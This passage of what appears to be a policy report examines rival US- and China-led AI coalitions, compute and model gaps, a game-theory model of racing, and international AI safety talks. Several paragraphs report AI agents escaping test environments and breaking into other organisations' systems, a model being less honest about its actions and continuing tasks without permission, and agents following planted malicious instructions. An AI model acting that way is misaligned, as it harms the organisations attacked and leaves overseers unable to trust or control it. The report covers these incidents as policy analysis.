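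In *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), another copy of the Reuters report, an unnamed American official explained the purpose more plainly: "You can't have it both ways." The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington objected that such actions would "serve no one's interests".

Accounts conflict on whether Washington sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats that caution but also describes the 35 countries as "now receiving the letter". Caixin Global's English digest of García-Herrero's commentary states that Singapore received a letter in August instructing it to choose. The digest is weak evidence because Caixin labels it as AI-generated, it gives no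 source for the claim, and its opening paragraph says only that Washington "reportedly" issued a warning.

More careful accounts left open whether the letter was sent. On 21 August The Times of Central Asia noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position, and in September Wong and colleagues wrote of "whether or not Washington ever sends the letter". None of these accounts cites a final text or a government that confirmed receiving one, so it is certain only that American officials drafted the letter.

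By late October the question mattered less, because the State Department had publicly taken much the same position. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) quotes the department's statement to the Associated Press, which objected only to partners "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. That wording leaves Washington some discretion. A government could sign WAICO's agreement, attend a yearly meeting and argue that its participation was not substantive. The Chinese embassy replied that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other".

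Kazakhstan has not had to leave either group. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, its national telecommunications company signed an initial data center agreement with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. On 9 November, the title of an opinion article in the Astana Times still referred to the country's "dual AI partnerships" (Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*). Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration six days later, but neither did the 15 other countries that had joined Pax Silica after India, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

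### Singapore and Southeast Asia

Singapore would be a harder case for Washington than Kazakhstan, because it helped found Pax Silica. In May 2026 the Trump administration assured Singapore that membership did not require it to choose between the two powers, according to the Caixin Global digest. China has since invited Singapore to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told Parliament in September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other partners. She added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either coalition, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Singapore was still considering the invitation in late October.

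ASEAN's members are divided. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while SESEC lists Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam as members of WAICO. Thailand and Timor-Leste have joined neither. ASEAN would therefore find it hard to endorse one coalition, but it could defend each member's right to join both.

Indonesia's government wants to work with both sides. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice chair of the country's National Economic Council, whom Chan and Tang quote. The Australian company Firmus is due to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027 at a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam, with Indonesia supplying the land and power. Malaysia has described its policy as neutrality, and a former trade minister said this included buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to Wong and colleagues. Wong and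 colleagues think such hedging can succeed if ASEAN countries build up their own abilities. Malaysia, for instance, needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. For Cambodia and Laos, they consider basic skills far more urgent than hedging.

China and the United States have pressured Southeast Asian governments for decades. Nanyang Technological University's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) quotes Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at the Singapore university, as saying that the two powers are now "much more prepared to do so publicly". Public demands are harder to satisfy quietly. A minister who might have limited cooperation with China in private will hesitate once Washington has publicly demanded it.

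### How far the two memberships overlap

As of November, Pax Silica had 26 member countries and WAICO had 38, of which 37 are known by name. Only Kazakhstan appears on both lists. If membership of the two were unrelated, one would expect about five countries in common (26 × 37 ÷ 193).

Pax Silica and WAICO share only one member, which suggests a divided world but doesn't show that the coalitions divided it. Most members of Pax Silica were already American allies or security partners, and most members of WAICO were developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. The membership lists would look the same if each government had simply joined the power it already worked with. Better evidence would be a country that wanted to join both but gave up one because of the American warning. No country has publicly said it did this, although one that did would probably not announce it.

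About 130 of the UN's 193 member states belong to neither coalition. The two have 62 named members between them, or 63 with WAICO's unnamed one. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, but only seven of its 27 members have also joined as countries. If the other 20, including France, are counted as attached to Pax Silica, about 110 states belong to neither. Bean includes Taiwan among Pax Silica's participants, but it is not a UN member, so it does not affect these figures.

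Some countries that have joined neither coalition still deal with both sides. Saudi Arabia has an agreement with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September its AI company Humain released a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model. Chan and Tang cite figures from AidData, an American research center, showing that China has provided grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. They name seven of the largest recipients, of which four (Cameroon, Kenya, Senegal and Zambia) are in WAICO and three (Bangladesh, Ghana and Nigeria) are not.

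Even close US allies mix suppliers. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told the Associated Press that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". The formal division between the coalitions is therefore much sharper than the division in the technology that countries use.

### When joining both pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why some governments might ignore an American warning and others obey it. Suppose a state in the American coalition values that membership at 10 and membership of the Chinese coalition at 3. If it joins the Chinese coalition too, the United States will expel it with probability *p*.

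If the state stays only in the American coalition, it has 10. If it joins both and the United States does nothing, it has 13. If the United States expels it, it has 3. The expected value of joining both is therefore

13 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p* = 13 − 10*p*

This is more than 10 when 3 is greater than 10*p*, so the state gains by joining both if *p* is below 0.3. In general, the state gains if *p* is less than the value of Chinese membership divided by the value of American membership.

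| Situation | Value of American membership | Value of Chinese membership | Joining both pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 3 | *p* is below 0.3 |
| China improves its offer | 10 | 6 | *p* is below 0.6 |
| The United States improves its offer | 15 | 3 | *p* is below 0.2 |
| The state gains little from the American coalition | 2 | 3 | always |

A credible threat changes the decision by raising *p*. If the state thought the risk of expulsion was 0.1, joining both would be worth 12. If a letter from Washington convinced it that the risk was 0.4, joining both would be worth only 9, and it would stay out of WAICO. China could win it back by raising the value of its offer from 3 to 6, which would make joining both worth 12 again.

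The United States could also improve its offer, but that works only together with some threat. If *p* is zero, the state gains 3 by joining both, however much it values the American coalition. A threat alone works best on countries that value American membership highly, most of which had little interest in WAICO anyway. It has no effect on a country that would rather lose the American coalition than miss the Chinese one.

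The calculation assumes that an expelled state loses all 10, but Pax Silica membership is not worth that much by itself. Members' access to American chips depends on export licenses and contracts, which could continue after expulsion. If a state would lose only 2, it would benefit from joining both even if expulsion were certain, because the gain of 3 would exceed the loss. To make the threat serious, Washington would have to make access to chips depend on membership. So far it has not even offered such access as a reward for joining, as Singapore found in November.

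The United States' treatment of Kazakhstan is other governments' best evidence about *p*. Each month that Kazakhstan remains in both groups without a penalty makes the American warning less credible. If the United States expelled it, others would take the warning seriously, but the United States could lose access to Kazakh minerals. American officials therefore have a reason to keep their position vague. Singapore also has a reason to wait, because it keeps its present benefits and can still join WAICO after seeing what happens to Kazakhstan.

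### What swing states can do

A state may be able to act as a go-between as well as collect benefits from both sides. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical ability and room to maneuver between the United States and China. Tran argues that because nobody fully understands how advanced AI models reach their answers, regulators rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials when they don't know exactly how a medicine works. This gives influence to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Since the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI, a capable country trusted by both could do some of the checking, or translate between their rules.

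Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India and finds three strategies: delaying commitments while keeping ties with both powers, aligning with one power on only some matters, and acting as go-betweens on rules and standards. If this is right, swing states could reduce the rivalry, and demanding that they choose a side would leave even fewer countries able to do so.

A comparison of three cases can show how such a strategy works and suggest which conditions matter, but it can't show how often the strategy succeeds, because all three countries are unusually capable. A country like Lesotho could not sell trusted audits to Washington and Beijing. The comparison also can't easily separate a swing state's influence from what the great powers would have done anyway. And the three strategies fit almost any behavior short of full alignment or complete neutrality, which makes the theory hard to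 disprove.

All three countries have joined Pax Silica, and none has joined WAICO. Tran could describe this as selective alignment, since each still does business with China, but a skeptic could just as well say they have chosen a side. A clearer test would be whether both powers accept a safety certificate or audit from one of the three countries.

### Two precedents: a bank and a network

The United States has twice tried to keep its partners out of a Chinese project, with very different results. The first project was the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi proposed in 2013. American officials worried about its lending standards and discouraged allies from joining. Britain applied anyway in March 2015, and an American official complained to the Financial Times about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea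 and Australia by the end of the month. Of the seven countries that later founded Pax Silica, all but the United States and Japan were among the bank's 57 founding members.

The United States did not seriously punish any of them, so *p* in the calculation above was close to zero. Members gained a vote on loans and a chance for their companies to win contracts. The bank also did little to deepen the rivalry. It soon agreed to finance projects jointly with the World Bank. Relations between Washington and Beijing grew much worse in later years, but mainly because of trade, technology and military competition.

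The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is the best precedent for thinking that joint membership is harmless. The comparison with WAICO is imperfect, because many rich democracies joined the bank but no OECD member has joined WAICO. Lending for roads and power lines also raises fewer fears about leaking military technology than cooperation on AI does.

The campaign against Huawei began in earnest in 2018, when Australia barred the company from its 5G networks and the United States pressed other allies to do the same. Threats alone had mixed results. Despite American warnings about intelligence sharing, Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made anywhere with American technology. Huawei would now have to use unfamiliar components, so British security officials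 concluded that they could no longer be confident in its equipment. In July the government ordered the equipment's removal, a decision also influenced by opposition within the governing party.

The United States also tried to build a coalition by asking governments to endorse the Clean Network, a program to exclude Huawei and other Chinese suppliers it considered untrustworthy. Brazil declared its support for the program's principles in November 2020 by signing a non-binding American statement. The statement committed it to little in practice, and Brazil allowed Huawei equipment in its 5G networks the next year. Brazil is now a founding member of WAICO.

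The campaign deepened the rivalry mainly through the chip restrictions. Huawei and the Chinese government responded by investing heavily in domestic chips, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. That response made American officials more worried about Chinese chipmaking and strengthened the case for further controls, much as in a security dilemma.

For AI, the August letter resembles the warnings that Britain initially ignored, and the November chip rule resembles the restrictions that changed its mind. A government in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur can sign another agreement in Shanghai with few consequences, but it can't fill a large data center with Nvidia chips without American permission. The chip rules are more likely than the letter to determine which power's technology such a government uses, but they are also more likely to provoke Beijing.

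## Whether one side's lead would make AI safer

Advocates of a coalition of democracies predict that a lead over China would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down when its models looked dangerous without falling behind. The entente strategy depends on this prediction. It will come true only if the coalition keeps its lead, the lead is long enough for useful safety work, and the companies and governments that hold the lead use it for that work.

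### The gap in compute

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips are probably inside. It estimates that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would be about 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

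A single site is a poor measure of a country's AI capacity, and national comparisons vary widely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, while the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the total computing power of the chips the two companies make. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data center power capacity in the United States and over 24 in China.

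| Comparison | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips made by Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| National AI compute | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| National compute | About 7 to 1 | Wang |
| Power capacity of data centers | About 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |

The gap in data center power capacity is much smaller because that measure leaves out the chips inside. China evidently has the electricity and the sites but lacks good chips, so the United States could give away much of its lead by loosening its export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

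China's own chip industry is improving, but so is Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Chinese developers are already building on domestic chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a site equipped only with Chinese chips and switched part of it on. If Z.ai fills it, the site will be considerably larger than Horinger. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The chip forecasts suggest that they will have until at least 2028 if the export controls hold.

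### The gap in models

The best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in November 2026, and Brookings put it at "several months or more". Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's AI Index compares models by their scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese one had fewer than 1,000, but by March 2026 the difference had nearly disappeared. However, Arena is a weak test of frontier models, because most visitors don't set problems hard enough to separate them.

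A ninefold advantage in compute produces such a short lead partly because the Americans divide their chips among several competing companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

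China could also shorten the American lead by concentrating its chips. *Why America Wins*, an older forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States has five times as much compute as China but leads by only three to six months, because the Chinese government pools part of the country's chips in one national project. As of early 2026, the government had not done this.

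### How followers catch up

Open-weight releases help everyone who is behind, including American companies. They also limit what a cautious leader can achieve. Suppose an American developer holds back a model because it could help people make weapons. If a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable model seven months later, defenders gain seven months to prepare, but the danger still arrives, and nobody can recall the weights.

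On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. It takes revenue that American labs need to buy chips, and it leads engineers to build their tools around Chinese models, even in the United States, which leads the coalition. It does not directly make Chinese models more capable, and a company that runs a free model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to power some training.

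Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is a more disputed way to catch up. It costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as standard practice.

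Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement matters for safety policy because it affects what would happen if American developers slowed down. If the official is right, Chinese companies depend on copying new American models, so they would slow down too. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would keep advancing and the American lead would disappear.

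Parrack calls a lead in AI "functionally illusory" if another state can take most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or a lab's research secrets, and he thinks American labs are not on course to stop a government from stealing them. Keeping a lead therefore requires better security as well as more chips.

### What a lead is worth in time

A measure developed by METR, an organization that tests AI models, makes it possible to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower is improving at the same rate as the leader, then

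leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lead in months ÷ 3.6)

A lead of 7.2 months equals two doublings in the length of tasks a model can complete, or a factor of four. If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, the follower's can complete tasks that take a person six hours.

| Lead | Doublings | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | 2 |
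| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 7.2 months | 2 | 4 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 |

Wang's estimate of six to nine months thus corresponds to a factor of about three to six, and the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario to a factor of 10 to 100.

These ratios do not measure how useful or dangerous a model is. A model that fails half the time may be useless for work that has to be right. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may be slower in running a factory or planning a military campaign. The time horizon also does not show whether a model is honest and obeys its users, or how many copies its owner can afford to run.

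A larger ratio also does not give the leader more time for safety work. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a 7.2-month lead would be worth a factor of 16 instead of four, but the leader's safety researchers would still have 7.2 months. They might get more done if AI sped up their work too, but they would have to control systems that were improving twice as fast.

Whether a 7.2-month lead is enough depends on how long alignment takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the United States used its whole lead and let China draw level, it would gain less time than that. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, is skeptical for another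 reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without giving up its advantage. He wants labs to limit the compute they use to develop new models while they keep selling existing ones. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even with equally good models, the United States could then put far more AI to work in its economy and armed forces. It could also use twice as much compute for research as China and slowly extend its lead.

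This plan is the best answer to the objection that a lead of a few months is too short. It relies on the lead in chips, which is large and fairly durable, instead of the lead in models. However, it assumes that many copies of a model are a good substitute for a better one. If a slightly more capable system could break into any network the older ones defend, having more copies would help much less. The plan also fails if China obtains the chips or the research secrets.

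### A model of racing

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study whether developers with a lead would use it for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

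A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower gains by overtaking if

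*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d* ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, but will lose the race if it is more careful than that.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

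In the model, a longer lead makes AI safer, as advocates of a coalition claim, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Measures that double both, as in the bottom row, leave safety unchanged. Export controls could have this effect, because they hold China back and also convince its leaders that an American victory would be dangerous for them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information generally increases the danger. Take two teams with *e* at 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. A team that knows it is close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. This is a problem for proposals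 that governments watch each other's progress, but the result applies only to knowledge of capability. The teams in the model can't make a safety agreement, so the result may not hold if inspections let them enforce one.

Having more teams also reduces safety. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and capabilities are spread between 0 and 1, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (*n* × *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. Six companies with an enmity of 0.25 would choose about 0.67. If a coalition merged its members' companies into one project and China did the same, the two resulting teams could both choose 1 at the same enmity. But if the merger tripled the enmity to 0.75, they would choose about 0.67 again. A coalition can therefore reduce racing among its members and increase it between blocs, and the model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

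Pax Silica has so far done little for the first of these. It coordinates governments and suppliers, while the leading developers outside China are nearly all American and still compete with one another. The US government could make rules for all of them without allies. In his September essay, Amodei calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, but notes that some kinds of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support.

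The model makes the strong assumptions that one project wins everything, that a follower can't catch up later by copying, that each team knows how much risk it is taking, and that safety work always slows a team down. In practice, a company whose models misbehave may lose months fixing them. A leader can also lose its advantage through distillation and open weights without anyone neglecting safety. The model is more useful for showing how a lead and hostility interact than for estimating the risk from any real race.

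### Who has slowed down

Developers have sometimes delayed or canceled models for safety reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, noting that it could not take the weights back after release. It published the model less than a month later. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not safe enough, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission. It was also more capable, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value. The delay was again short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

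OpenAI had particular reasons for caution. Over the summer its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into systems including Hugging Face's. Parrack says that the company has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents, and that forced pauses, failed training runs and the canceled release have set it back by weeks to months. He argues that OpenAI might have progressed just as fast at a steadier pace.

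The incidents also changed what the industry was willing to say. On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay came out, the four biggest AI labs within nine hours endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and had begun working with them by November. This lets outsiders check a slowdown but does not slow development. As ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, agreeing was easier than putting the agreement into practice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should set the pace at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could help it stay ahead.

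The US government has acted once to hold back models, with its 18-day order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. In late September the White House and the leading companies signed an accord on superintelligence that includes internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The Axios reporter Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

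Competition has been a common reason for not slowing AI development. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, although it promised to remain more cautious than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to make such promises while its competitors raced ahead.

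These companies were worried at least as much about one another as about China. A longer American lead over China would not relieve the pressure they put on one another. OpenAI would still fear losing customers to Anthropic and Google even if Chinese models were two years behind.

The argument that slowing AI development would help China returned as soon as the labs endorsed a slowdown. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had posted repeatedly on social media that week about winning in AI. Hal Brands was more open to a slowdown in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), but wanted Washington to ensure that China also showed restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a full pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful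 AI first. He proposed laws to limit how fast companies let AI improve itself.

The developers' restraint mostly followed specific failures, at a time when the American lead in models was only months long. This suggests that a frightening incident slows a company down more than a comfortable lead does. An advocate of the coalition could reply that nobody has had a two-year lead, so nobody knows how a government would use one. But the United States already has several times China's computing power, which on Parrack's argument gives it room to slow down, and its government has chosen to press ahead. All these cases are American, so they don't show how China would behave if it were ahead.

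## Where rivals and allies have coordinated on AI safety

Governments have worked on AI safety in groups of like-minded states, at large summits, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between the United States and China. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a binding limit on what a developer may build.

| Venue | Members | United States | China | Output | Obligations |
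|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Ten founding members | Yes | No | Three joint tests | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | No, but American companies signed | No | Statement | Voluntary promises on outside testing and incident alerts |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Statement; a continuing scientific report | None |
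| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 countries and organizations | No | Yes | Statement | None |
| UN scientific panel and Geneva dialogue (2026) | 40 experts; all UN members | Opposed | Yes | Yearly reports and meetings | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Two | Yes | Yes | One session; an agreement to set up the channel | No detailed terms published |
| WAICO (2026) | 38 founding members | No | Yes | No safety work yet | None on safety |

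### Joint tests among like-minded states

In November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models. A year later, an international network of such bodies met for the first time in San Francisco, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had removed the word from their names earlier that year.

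The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in late 2024, on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, mainly to learn whether different laboratories could get comparable results. The second covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, then had both people and another AI model judge the answers. They found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A government that relies on a developer's English-language tests may therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own citizens.

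The third test, in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving AI agents. The testers treated it mainly as a study of method, because testing agents was so new. This work is useful because a shared test only helps if different laboratories get the same results from it. But the network does not certify models, and no government has to act on its results. The United States helped lead the first test but is not among the nine members listed as taking part in the other two.

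No Chinese institute belongs to the network, but its members can still test China's open models, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by the testers. The commerce secretary presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but using it this way gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American safety tests are partly meant to promote American models.

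Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Still, the call shows that allied governments can get promises from American developers when the US government does not join.

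### Summits that China attended

China's best-known commitment alongside the United States predates both coalitions. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and keep talking. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that group, so the division between statements shared with China and testing among like-minded governments dates from the first summit.

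The most durable result of Bletchley was a scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI, which Yoshua Bengio has led since its first edition. Chinese and American representatives sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. Time reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign its ministerial statement. The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China and about 60 other countries and organizations signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Trump administration objected to the statement's emphasis on regulation. Signing required little of China, because the statement dealt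 much more with access and energy use than with catastrophic risk.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from the United States and from Paraguay, which joined Pax Silica four months later. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

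The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. It was open to every member state, making it the widest of these venues, but the format excludes military AI and produces a summary by the chairs rather than rules. The panel could be more useful than the dialogue, because governments that disagree about policy might still accept the same account of the risks.

The UN Security Council discussed AI safety on 23 September, the day before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed following these with ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting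 of incidents.

Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems over the summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead. A rule restricting open-weight models to keep them from attackers would also have prevented Hugging Face from using that model.

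### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments did not hold the first official AI talks of his presidency until September.

Those talks took place in New York shortly before the leaders met again in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), which reports a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Holding the talks within an existing trade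 negotiation was useful because senior people were already meeting. It also meant discussing AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

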